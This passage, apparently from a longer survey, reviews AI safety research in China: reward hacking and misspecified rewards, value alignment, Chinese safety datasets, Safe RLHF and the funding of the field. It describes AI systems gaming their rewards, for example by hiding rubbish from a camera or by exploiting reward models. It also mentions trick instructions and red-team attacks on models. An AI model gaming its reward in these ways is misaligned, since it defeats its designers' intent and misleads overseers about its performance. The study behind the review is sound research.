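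The robot now maximises the reward model's score, but the model may also be wrong. If the score is based on a camera's view of the room, the robot can raise it by pushing rubbish out of view. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), learned rewards avoid the most obvious mistakes but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments. Language models trained on human feedback often produce text that gets a high score from the reward model but that human raters judge to be poor. An agent might also find inputs that fool the reward model, as adversarial examples fool an image classifier.

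Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), working at Caltech and Berkeley, found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward and less of the true one. They built four test environments with deliberately faulty rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks, the training time, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations. In some cases behaviour changed suddenly once an agent passed a certain level of ability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

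### Searching for Chinese papers by name

Two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no Chinese-affiliated papers on reward hacking from 2016 to 2022. One search was for "reward hacking" with "China university" added, and the other was for "reward hacking" with "Tsinghua". Together they returned 14 different papers, four of them from those years. This is only weak evidence that no such work exists, because the searches did not cover "reward tampering", "specification gaming" (another name for reward hacking) or any Chinese terms.

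The cluster study by Toner and Acharya is also inconclusive. Their keywords included "specification gaming" and "wireheading" (an agent taking control of its own reward signal), but not "reward hacking". Their method could also miss papers spread thinly across other clusters.

The idea of reward hacking reached a large Chinese audience in 2021 through a computer game, described in *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The game's designers gave an AI wolf 10 points for catching a sheep, and deducted 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 points for every second. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf had learned to run into a rock, since this lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful chase. Many people on the social network Weibo compared the wolf to exhausted young workers who had given up on promotion. Others discussed AI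 safety, and a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu collected 28 examples of AI systems that behaved in unexpected ways.

The wolf is a doubtful example of reward hacking. A 20-second chase loses the wolf 2 points, so chasing scores better on average than hitting a rock immediately if the wolf catches a sheep more than one time in ten. The scoring was therefore adequate for a competent wolf. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training. The episode is also evidence of public interest rather than academic research.

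### Faulty rewards in games and robot control

The Chinese research closest to the subject came partly from the games industry. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was written by researchers at the games company NetEase, Tianjin University, the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei. Designers of game-playing agents often add "shaping" rewards for intermediate events, such as picking up an object, to speed up learning. They have no rule for deciding how many points each event deserves, and bad choices can mislead the agent.

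Hu and colleagues let the algorithm learn how far to trust these extra rewards. The agent trains on

*r* + *z* · *f*

where *r* is the true reward, *f* is the shaping reward and *z* is a weight that can vary from one situation to another. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the agent's policy using the combined reward, and then adjusts *z* in whatever direction makes the resulting policy earn more of the true reward.

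One experiment used a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. The researchers deliberately supplied a harmful shaping reward, which took away 0.1 points whenever the agent moved the pole closer to upright. Agents that simply added this to the true reward performed poorly throughout. In the version with continuous control, the two best variants of the new method kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without a shaping reward. These variants learned negative values of *z*, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

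The method can repair a bad hint only if the designer has already written a correct true reward. If *r* rewards the cleaning robot for every item collected, and *f* is a sensible penalty for tipping out the bin, the algorithm will learn to ignore the penalty, because heeding it reduces the number of items collected. In the experiments with simulated robots, *f* similarly discouraged too much force at the joints, a limit that other researchers had introduced as a safety constraint. Hu and colleagues say they were interested only in maximising the true reward, and in some tasks their agents learned to use more force.

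In their statement on the work's social impact, they warn that "improper reward settings may be exploited by an RL algorithm", causing unexpected behaviour. This describes reward hacking without using the term. But the main benefit they mention is that engineers would spend less time adjusting rewards by hand. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that the method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. The pole experiment suggests that this objection is too harsh, although someone still has to supply both rewards.

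### Rewards with random errors

A correct reward can also reach the agent with errors, for example because of a faulty sensor. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018), presented in 2020 at AAAI, a major AI conference, introduces a correction for such errors. All three researchers listed North American universities, so the paper is not Chinese-affiliated. The only visible link to China is "sjtu", a common abbreviation for Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in the web address of the code.

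Suppose the true reward is either 1 or 0, and the sensor reports the wrong one a quarter of the time. A true 1 then gives an average reading of 0.75 and a true 0 gives an average of 0.25. The method replaces each reading with a surrogate reward whose average is correct. If *e*₊ is the chance of reading a true 1 as 0, and *e*₋ the chance of reading a true 0 as 1, the surrogates are

- (1 − *e*₋) / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋) for a reading of 1, and
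- −*e*₋ / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋) for a reading of 0.

With both error rates at 0.25, a reading of 1 is corrected to 1.5 and a reading of 0 to −0.5. A true 1 then averages 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. The corrected readings are more spread out, so learning takes longer. In this example, the theoretical limit on the number of samples needed is four times as high as without errors.

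The error rates are usually unknown, so the agent estimates them. It records many reward readings for the same action in the same situation, treats the most frequent one as the true reward and counts how often the others differ. In tests on five Atari games with a noise level of 30%, the correction raised the average score by 80.8% over learning from the uncorrected rewards. Scores rose more than fourfold in Carnival, hardly changed in Phoenix and fell by about a third in Seaquest.

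This correction works on errors that vary at random around a true value, so it would not help the cleaning robot. The robot's counter correctly registers every item, including those it has already collected twice. A badly specified goal like this produces the same error every time, and repeated readings would only confirm the faulty reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge an earlier proof that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how its reward is corrupted, and they avoid this difficulty by assuming a particular pattern of errors. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also assumes that the observed reward depends on the true one.

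### Imitating an expert

In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert and needs no handwritten reward. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) studied how far an imitator can fall behind its expert. They worked at Nanjing University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the company Polixir.

They compared two methods. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, also trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator takes to be the expert's. For behavioural cloning, Xu and colleagues proved that

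expert's value − imitator's value ≤ 2√2 · *R* · √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here *R* is the largest possible reward for one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the two differ in the situations the expert visits. The quantity 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and γ = 0.995 to 200. Going from 100 to 200 steps quadruples this bound but only doubles the equivalent bound for GAIL.

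In behavioural cloning, small mistakes accumulate. An imitator that drifts slightly off course reaches situations missing from the expert's recordings, where it makes larger mistakes and drifts further. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) compares whole patterns of behaviour, including which situations the agent reaches, so its training discourages this drift. In tests with simulated robots and only three expert recordings, behavioural cloning fell behind GAIL as the number of relevant steps grew. With plenty of recordings, behavioural cloning was competitive again.

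This has some bearing on safety, since drifting into unfamiliar situations is a form of distributional shift and the discriminator is a kind of learned reward. Xu and colleagues also show that an overly simple discriminator can fail to detect a large difference in quality, and in the extreme case gives every behaviour the same score. But they treat this as a statistical problem, in which a richer discriminator can distinguish more behaviours but needs more data. They measure success by the expert's score on a reward they take to be correct, and their stated aims are to improve the theory of imitation and to learn from less data. They write in their impact statement that the work "does not present any direct societal consequence".

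### The scout game

Only one substantial study from these years with Chinese affiliations is explicitly about value alignment. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. It then tests whether a group of robots can infer a person's priorities during a task while the person learns the robots' current estimate of those priorities.

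The task is a computer game in which a human commander guides three robot scouts that have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. Four goals compete: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander receives a percentage for how much each goal matters, but can't share these percentages with the scouts. In each round, every scout proposes a move, which the commander accepts or rejects.

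The scouts begin by giving each goal a weight of 25%. They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a proposal if it serves the important goals:

P(accept) = e^(β*V*₁) / (e^(β*V*₁) + e^(β*V*₀))

*V*₁ is the value of the team's plan with the proposal and *V*₀ its value without it, each calculated by multiplying progress towards every goal by that goal's weight and adding the results. β describes how consistently the commander chooses the better option. Suppose a proposal adds 2 units of time saved and loses 2 units of exploration, with β = 1. A commander who gives time a weight of 0.7 and exploration 0.1 gains 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 from it, and accepts it 77% of the time. A commander with the two weights reversed accepts it 23% of the time. If the commander accepts, the scouts therefore raise their estimate of how much time matters to the commander.

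The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and a helpful commander would choose the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the truth, so the scouts can also learn from the seven combinations they did not receive. Yuan and colleagues compare this to conversation, where someone who asks for "warm" coffee implies that they don't want it hot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a similar model, in which a person teaches and a robot interprets the lesson.

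The researchers randomly assigned students from the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses to three groups. In one group, the scouts only made proposals. In another, they added a brief reason, and in the third, they added a full explanation of the gains, the drawbacks and their current estimate of the commander's priorities.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
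|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did participants get better at judging the scouts' estimate? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average length of play | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The agreement score, Kendall's τ, compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs, so if there are no ties, a score of 0.5 means the scouts ordered 4.5 pairs correctly on average, compared with three by guessing. The scouts learned something about the commander's priorities, but their knowledge was still rough.

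Explanations helped the scouts learn, presumably because participants who understood the proposals gave more useful answers. Full explanations helped the scouts learn no better than brief ones, but gave participants a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

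The researchers removed 13 people whose alignment results were unusually high or low, seven of them from the group with full explanations. Excluding people by their results can make the differences between groups look clearer than they were. *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), says that the robots aligned with the user's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game. The data support only the weaker claim that the scouts' estimates had largely stopped improving by then.

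The scouts also started with the complete list of goals and had to learn only their weights. If a commander cared about something else, such as leaving the area undamaged, the scouts could not have learned this from the commander's answers. The experiment therefore addresses how to balance known goals, which is one part of the specification problem, but leaves out the part that causes side effects.

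The paper is also only partly Chinese. Three of its nine authors listed BIGAI as an affiliation, and two of those also listed Peking University, but all three were affiliated with UCLA as well. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the work, most of which was done in California, with only some of the later analysis and writing done in Beijing. Chinese state media nevertheless covered the paper, according to the website of co-author Yixin Zhu, which also lists an invited talk at DeepMind.

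### Little interest or different names

One plausible explanation for the scarcity of this work is that Chinese researchers were not very interested in badly specified goals. Those who came close to the subject usually assumed that a correct reward already existed, and asked how to learn from bad hints or few examples. Toner and Acharya thought that much reward learning research worldwide also had other aims.

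The other explanation is that the work exists under different names. Hu and colleagues described reward hacking clearly but treated it as a problem of reward shaping, so a search for the usual English term would miss their paper. Engineers who adjust a robot's reward after it misbehaves may never publish the failure, or may mention it in a Chinese-language article about something else.

Differences in terminology probably explain part of the gap. But most of the papers found under other terms solve a different problem, which suggests that limited interest was the more important reason. Interest was limited outside China too. As late as January 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote that researchers had often observed reward hacking but not yet studied it systematically. If Chinese authors had contributed to 12% of papers on the subject, the share ETO found for AI safety overall, a random set of four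 papers would include none of theirs about 60% of the time. There was also concern in China about larger risks from AI. A 2021 paper there discussed the risks of strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas.

Chinese researchers later took up value alignment and reward hacking by name. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a paper from Wuhan University of Technology by Li, Shi and colleagues, treats value alignment as a cooperative game between a person and a robot. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Wuhan University and Fudan University, proposes ways to detect and reduce reward hacking in language models trained on human feedback. A faulty reward makes such a model a worse product, so developers have a practical reason to study the problem even if they have no particular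 interest in AI safety.

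## Datasets and tests for the safety of Chinese language models

Unsafe text became a practical problem for Chinese researchers in 2021, when Chinese groups were releasing conversational models such as EVA, which was trained on 1.4 billion exchanges. Such models learn to produce likely replies, and many likely replies on the internet are rude, prejudiced or dangerous. In DeepMind's terms, this is a specification problem, because training rewards likely replies even when they are not acceptable to the designer.

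Minlie Huang's conversational AI group at Tsinghua built datasets for measuring the safety of language models. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), written with co-authors at UCLA and Tencent, presented a list of unsafe behaviours and a dataset called DiaSafety. The group then produced two Chinese-language datasets with partners at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei. *COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covered offensive language, and *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) covered prejudice in a dataset called CDial-Bias.

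### How to build a safety dataset

Researchers first decide which kinds of text count as unsafe. They then collect examples from social media or from chatbots, usually by searching for keywords, since most text is harmless. Several people label each example, and the researchers use the majority label.

If the labellers often disagree, the categories are probably unclear. But people who guess will also agree some of the time, so researchers correct for chance:

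κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common labels, labellers who guess agree 50% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The researchers then train a classifier on some of the labelled examples and test it on the rest. Accuracy can be a poor measure when unsafe text is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a classifier flags 50, of which 40 really are unsafe. It is 93% accurate but misses 60 unsafe replies. The F1 score combines precision (here 40/50) with recall (40/100):

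F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.53

Finally, the classifier can judge thousands of chatbot replies, although any mistakes it makes carry over into the chatbots' scores.

| | DiaSafety | COLD | CDial-Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11,492 exchanges | 37,480 comments | 28,343 exchanges |
| Language | English | Chinese | Chinese |
| Main source | Reddit | Zhihu and Weibo | Zhihu |
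| Main labels | Safe, or unsafe in one of five ways | Offensive or not | Biased, neutral, anti-bias or irrelevant |
| Agreement, corrected for chance | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Classifier's score | F1 of 84.0% | 81% accuracy | F1 of 63.9% |

### Replies that are unsafe in context

"I think so" is a harmless sentence, but not as a reply to a racist remark. Sun and colleagues concentrated on such cases, and divided them into six categories:

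- Offending the user, for example with sarcasm.
- Risk ignorance, such as treating talk of suicide lightly.
- Unauthorised expertise, mainly medical advice from a general chatbot.
- Toxicity agreement, or endorsing a user's harmful statement.
- Biased opinion about race, gender or religion.
- Sensitive topic continuation, such as giving an opinion of a politician.

They collected no data for the last category, because what counts as sensitive "varies a lot with regions, cultures and even individuals".

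The labelling was difficult, and annotator agreement (κ) was only 0.24 for risk ignorance. Without the context, the classifier's F1 score fell from 84.0% to 70.6%. On the simpler task of separating safe from unsafe replies, it scored 85.7%. Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, scored 40.8% when given only the reply and 58.3% when also given the context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to such tools, since Sun and colleagues had already removed replies that were obviously toxic on their own.

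They then tested eight versions of three English-language chatbots. Blenderbot gave unsafe replies about 14% of the time, Plato-2 18% to 20%, and DialoGPT 24% to 29%. Larger versions were no safer. One version of Blenderbot endorsed toxic statements 45% of the time, perhaps because its developers had trained it to show empathy. The prompts were meant to provoke bad replies, so such replies would be much less common in ordinary conversation.

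### Offensive comments on Zhihu and Weibo

Deng and colleagues built COLD from comments about race, gender and region on Zhihu and Weibo. They labelled 500 by hand, trained a classifier on these and used it to score a larger batch. They sorted the batch into groups by score and checked about a tenth of each. If at least 90% of the checked labels were right, they accepted the whole group; otherwise, they relabelled it by hand. They repeated this for six rounds. Three people labelled each of the 5,323 comments in the test set.

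The resulting classifier did much better than existing methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of offensive comments found |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 51% |
| List of 14,000 sensitive words | 54% | 63% |
| Classifier trained on translated English comments | 60% | 72% |
| Baidu's text filter | 63% | 22% |
| COLD's classifier | 81% | 85% |

Its main weakness was comments that oppose prejudice, of which it classified only 38% correctly. An example is "Women are often discriminated against in the workplace, but I don't think it's right", where the first half resembles an offensive comment.

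Deng and colleagues used the comments as prompts for Chinese models. The classifier labelled 32% of replies from CPM, a general language model, as offensive, compared with 13% from CDialGPT and 11% from EVA, both chatbots. Human judges found similar rates on a sample of 100 prompts. Deng and colleagues suggest that the chatbots did better because their developers had cleaned the training data, and because CPM wrote longer replies, which were more likely to contain something offensive.

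They also report that anti-prejudice prompts were surprisingly likely to produce offensive replies. This finding is less reliable, because a model might well continue such a prompt with another anti-prejudice statement, which the classifier would probably mark as offensive by mistake.

### Social bias in conversation

Because prejudice is often subtler than insult, Zhou and colleagues asked labellers four questions about each reply in CDial-Bias: whether it makes sense without the question before it; whether it expresses bias, only discusses it, or does neither; which group it concerns; and whether its attitude is biased, neutral or opposed to bias. A reply was labelled biased if at least one of three labellers voted for that label, so the biased examples include some that the other two judged differently.

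The classifier's F1 score for biased replies was 59.9%. Baidu's filter scored 13.9%, below the 27.0% for random guessing, presumably because it flagged so few replies.

Zhou and colleagues then put 262 questions to four Chinese models, ten times each. CDialGPT and EVA gave fewer biased replies than CPM and EVA 2.0, partly because they avoided the subject. In a sample of 100 replies, CDialGPT answered "I don't know" 13 times. EVA 2.0, whose developers had selected training data for relevance, gave more informative answers but also the most biased ones. Measuring only bias would therefore favor chatbots that say very little.

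### English categories and Chinese additions

Most of the framework came from English-language research. Sun and colleagues based their categories partly on *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), which had found prejudice and offensive material in many dialogue datasets. They took the category of sensitive topics from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), by Jing Xu and colleagues. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) has 150,000 annotations of English posts, covering which groups a statement targets and what it implies. Zhou and colleagues later asked similar questions.

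Both Chinese datasets kept race and gender as categories, but neither had one for religion. The clearest addition was region, since prejudice against people from Henan, Shanghai or the north-east is common enough in China to need its own data. In CDial-Bias, training a classifier on the other topics helped it recognise gender bias, but was a poor substitute for training it on examples of regional bias. CDial-Bias also covers occupation, including programmers and rural migrant workers, and its keywords for race include Uyghurs, Hui and Mongolians.

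A classifier trained on 59,000 translated English comments was 91% accurate on other translated comments, but only 60% accurate on the Chinese Offensive Language Dataset (COLD). Chinese researchers adopted the problem and the method from English-language research, but they had to build new data because translation alone was not enough.

### Protecting users or serving censorship

The Chinese state also classifies text as safe or unsafe, so the same work could protect users or help censors. This overlap is easier to see in a later Tsinghua benchmark. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the DiaSafety categories to eight kinds of unsafe content and added six kinds of instructions designed to trick a model.

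*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes state-linked organisations' own tests. These include Fangsheng, a testing platform run by a think tank inside the industry ministry, and a technical standard from TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity.

| Subject | The three datasets, 2021–2022 | Tsinghua benchmark, 2023 | State-linked tests that IAPS describes |
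|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insults | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Self-harm and medical advice | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Political topics | A category without data | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public morality | No | Yes | Yes |

The early datasets mostly support the view that the aim was to protect users. Their definitions of harm concern people: someone in distress, a patient who needs a doctor, or a group that others insult. COLD's keywords include Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, but as places whose people may face prejudice, and the labelling guidelines do not ask about criticism of the government. The results for Baidu's filter also support this view. Baidu designed it to catch pornography, violence, terrorism, political sensitivity and abuse, but it missed 78% of the offensive comments in COLD, so the kind of filtering the state already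 expected had left the problem of offensive language largely unsolved.

Deng and colleagues expected managers of social platforms to use COLD to improve their filters, but a platform can retrain such a filter on any labels it likes. The comments in COLD came from sites that had already removed some speech, so the data cannot show what people would have written without moderation. The labellers for CDial-Bias all came from mainland China and had similar cultural backgrounds, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how the labellers judged bias.

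The 2023 benchmark by Sun and colleagues gives this view more support. They worry about models that "reflect incorrect social values" and say that discriminatory text can undermine social stability. Their example of an unsafe reply on sensitive topics agrees that American military aid would intensify the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT had the highest overall score, but in this category it scored 90.0%, below the 93.9% of ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller Chinese model. When Sun and colleagues released 100,000 further prompts, they withheld those on sensitive topics.

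A rule against political opinions may be meant to protect users rather than to censor. The idea came from American chatbot researchers, who worried that a chatbot that took sides would upset some of its users. A Chinese company also has to satisfy the state, so a refusal to discuss politics may serve both purposes. Protecting users is the better explanation for the datasets of 2021 and 2022, but from 2023 the two aims are much harder to separate.

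The 2023 benchmark's leaderboard contradicts Sun and colleagues' conclusion that trick instructions make every model less safe. Several older models scored higher on trick instructions than on ordinary prompts (48.9% versus 36.2% for BLOOM, for instance). Perhaps these models were too weak to follow the instructions.

### Safe RLHF

The usual way to prevent unsafe replies is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. People want replies to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. A full answer to the question "How to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a labeller who has to choose one reply must weigh helpfulness against harm.

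For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had labellers rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The labellers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. All eight authors were at Peking University, and the last author, Yaodong Yang, had also led work on safe reinforcement learning for several agents.

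The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, *R*. If one reply scores 2 points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88% of the time. The safety judgements train a cost model, *C*, whose score is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. The language model then trains to

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0

where E means the average over prompts and replies, and *d* makes the limit stricter. This is the constrained form from safe reinforcement learning, and Dai and colleagues likewise enforce it with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

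The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small English-language model. Some of the first prompts came from open safety datasets, probably including the Tsinghua collection. For later rounds, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that worked. On the team's own test prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the replies more helpful. The team also tried seven fixed penalties for harm in place of the adjustable multiplier, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

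However, this limit applies only to the average cost across replies, as in CPO and its successors, so it permits an occasional very harmful reply. Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every possible reply, but relaxed it because that was too hard to guarantee. The cost model also makes mistakes, which a language model could in principle learn to exploit. In the last round, it correctly classified 86% of replies as safe or unsafe.

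Later researchers worked on the missing guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing that the trained model will meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms, which do not use a separate reward model, converge to the best solution. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the limits, as in the 2016 problem of safe exploration.

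### Testing Chinese models in 2026

The early datasets remain in use. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) still takes COLD as its main source, although *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a survey, had warned that online language may have changed since COLD was collected. Tests have also moved from research models to commercial ones. *BiasAsker* (2023) tested systems from companies including OpenAI, Google, Baidu and Tencent, and up to 33% of its questions triggered biased behaviour. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covered discrimination alongside "violation of values" and commercial violations, so the same test now covers both protecting people and meeting state requirements.

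By 2024, Chinese benchmarks also had questions about more serious dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and power-seeking by AI systems, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI, which now monitors such risks in leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of its monitoring platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

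## Who paid for the research and where it was published

Public money for research on robustness and explainability was available in China from at least 2018, and in 2020 the science ministry explicitly invited proposals on AI safety. None of the ministry's main AI calls between 2018 and 2022 asked for work on value alignment. Researchers also had to publish where their employers wanted them to, which favoured problems with an accepted test. Funding and publishing requirements both help explain why Chinese groups wrote far more about attacks than about faulty rewards.

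### The funding of three papers

The Tsinghua group that developed the momentum attack in 2017 thanked six funders at the end of its paper: the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a Tsinghua research institute, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research Asia, and a joint institute of Tsinghua and Intel. Chinese public money and three American companies thus supported the attack, which later won a contest organised by Google.

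The note does not give the amount from each source or what the money was for. The national foundation's grant numbers include the year of the award, and the five in this note date from 2013 to 2016. The group therefore probably did not describe the momentum attack in those grant applications, and more likely used broad machine learning grants for a problem that had become interesting.

The funders named in a paper's acknowledgements are weak evidence of the researchers' motives. A researcher who worries about accidents may describe the work as security because a funder prefers that, while another may mention safety in a grant application but care mainly about beating the best published score. Groups with several grants also have a reason to list them all, since each funder expects to see results.

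The scout game, the main study of value alignment, received funding from DARPA, and a 2021 study of the risks of strong AI received funding from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Neither depended on the main Chinese science funders the way the momentum attack did, but three papers are too few to establish a pattern.

### The science ministry's calls

The Ministry of Science and Technology chooses subjects in advance and invites groups to compete for them. It runs the National Key R&D Programme, which covers most fields of applied research, and a set of long-term projects called "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", one of which is on "new-generation AI". *New-Generation Artificial Intelligence: 2018 Project Guide* (2018) and similar guides for 2020, 2021 and 2022 describe what the ministry would pay for. Across the four guides, it offered about 2.4 billion yuan for 75 research tasks.

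| Year | Planned state funding | Tasks | Subjects closest to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | Attacks on neural networks and explainability, within a task on new kinds of network |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | A separate task on AI safety theory and a verification platform |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Adversarial examples and poisoned data, within a task on privacy; robustness, within a task on causal reasoning |
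| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | Explainable foundation models; laws for trustworthy AI |

The 2020 task was the only one of the 75 devoted to technical AI safety. The ministry wanted methods for testing and for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. It also wanted "certifiably robust" models, which are proven to give the same answer when the input is altered by less than a certain amount. The verification methods had to work on at least three common types of deep learning model with a million or more parameters, and the winning team had to build a platform where attackers and defenders could test their methods against each other.

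In DeepMind's terms, this covers robustness and part of assurance, but not specification. For example, a proof can show that a controller always keeps a robot's speed below a limit, but not that speed was the right thing to limit.

An earlier draft of the 2020 guide listed the task as basic research, under the name "basic theory and verification models for AI safety", alongside subjects such as brain-inspired networks. The final version moved it to "key common technologies" and added the attack and defence platform.

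Tasks in basic theory needed no outside money, but participants in key technologies had to raise at least two yuan for every yuan from the state, which affected who could afford to take part. The guide gives no budgets for individual tasks. If the ministry had divided the 560 million yuan equally, the safety task would have received about 25 million, and its participants would have had to raise at least another 50 million. A company that sold face recognition might well have helped pay for defences against attacks, but it is harder to think of one that would have paid for research on side effects in 2020.

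The ministry also revised its plans in 2018. The draft for comment already included explainability in the task on new networks, and the final version added attacks and *anquan* (safety or security). Neither version explains the change. Researchers may have influenced it, because the ministry uses outside experts to prepare its guides. Under the 2022 guide, these experts should not normally apply for the money themselves. So when a call and a wave of papers share a subject, the call may have encouraged the papers, or researchers already working on the subject may have persuaded the ministry to include it.

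Some problems from the 2016 list appear in the guides without being labeled as safety problems. One 2018 task was about intelligent systems whose performance drops sharply when the setting changes, which is a fair description of distributional shift. The ministry put it under "adaptive perception". A 2021 task on causal reasoning was to develop models that depend less on new data resembling the training data. Another 2018 task aimed to keep people involved in decisions to avoid "loss of control" of a system because of AI's limits. This is fairly close to the purpose of human oversight, although the task was mainly about combining human and machine abilities to solve complex problems.

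None of the four guides mentions value alignment, reward hacking or side effects by name. The closest task, from 2022, was about machines that infer people's intentions while working with them. Its targets included raising users' trust in the system by at least 20%, which is a poor substitute for alignment because people can trust a machine that has misunderstood them.

### The science foundation, Beijing and companies

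The National Natural Science Foundation of China mainly supports basic research that scientists propose themselves, so it can pay for work on subjects that no official has listed. It also runs programmes with set themes. *Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods: 2022 Project Guide* (2022) describes one of these and names poor explainability and poor robustness to adversarial examples among the main weaknesses of deep learning. The programme aims to address them by combining learning with explicit rules, so that models are no longer "black boxes". It treats vulnerability to attack as a sign that the science is incomplete, which is closer to the safety interpretation of adversarial examples than the ministry's language of attack and defence is.

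The programme was still running in 2026, and that year's guide again begins with poor robustness and explainability. Its budget is a poor measure of spending on safety. Medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics were prominent in the priorities for 2023, according to an English translation of the National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). Although the programme has "explainable" in its title, a group could therefore receive money from it to predict the properties of a new material.

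The ministry listed explainability as early as 2018 and in every later guide, so a lack of official interest is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese research lagged in interpretability. Explainability was one item in a long list, though, so it may not have received much money.

Beijing's city government funded research through its own science foundation and its support for BAAI. Scientists in BAAI's main scheme were free to work on safety but had no particular reason to. BAAI had also advertised for researchers with experience of interpretability and of attacks on language systems, according to *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, an 80,000 Hours careers guide that describes the field as of 2021. The guide names Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI as companies that had worked on adversarial attacks.

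Robustness research could also be a small part of a larger project. A laboratory at Beihang University, the main academic base of *RobustART*, develops tools to find hidden defects in AI models and protect the models from attack. The laboratory's *Project Introduction* presents this work as one of three parts of a plan to build an open-source community for Chinese AI, alongside basic software and applications. Someone reading a list of grants would probably classify such a project as software.

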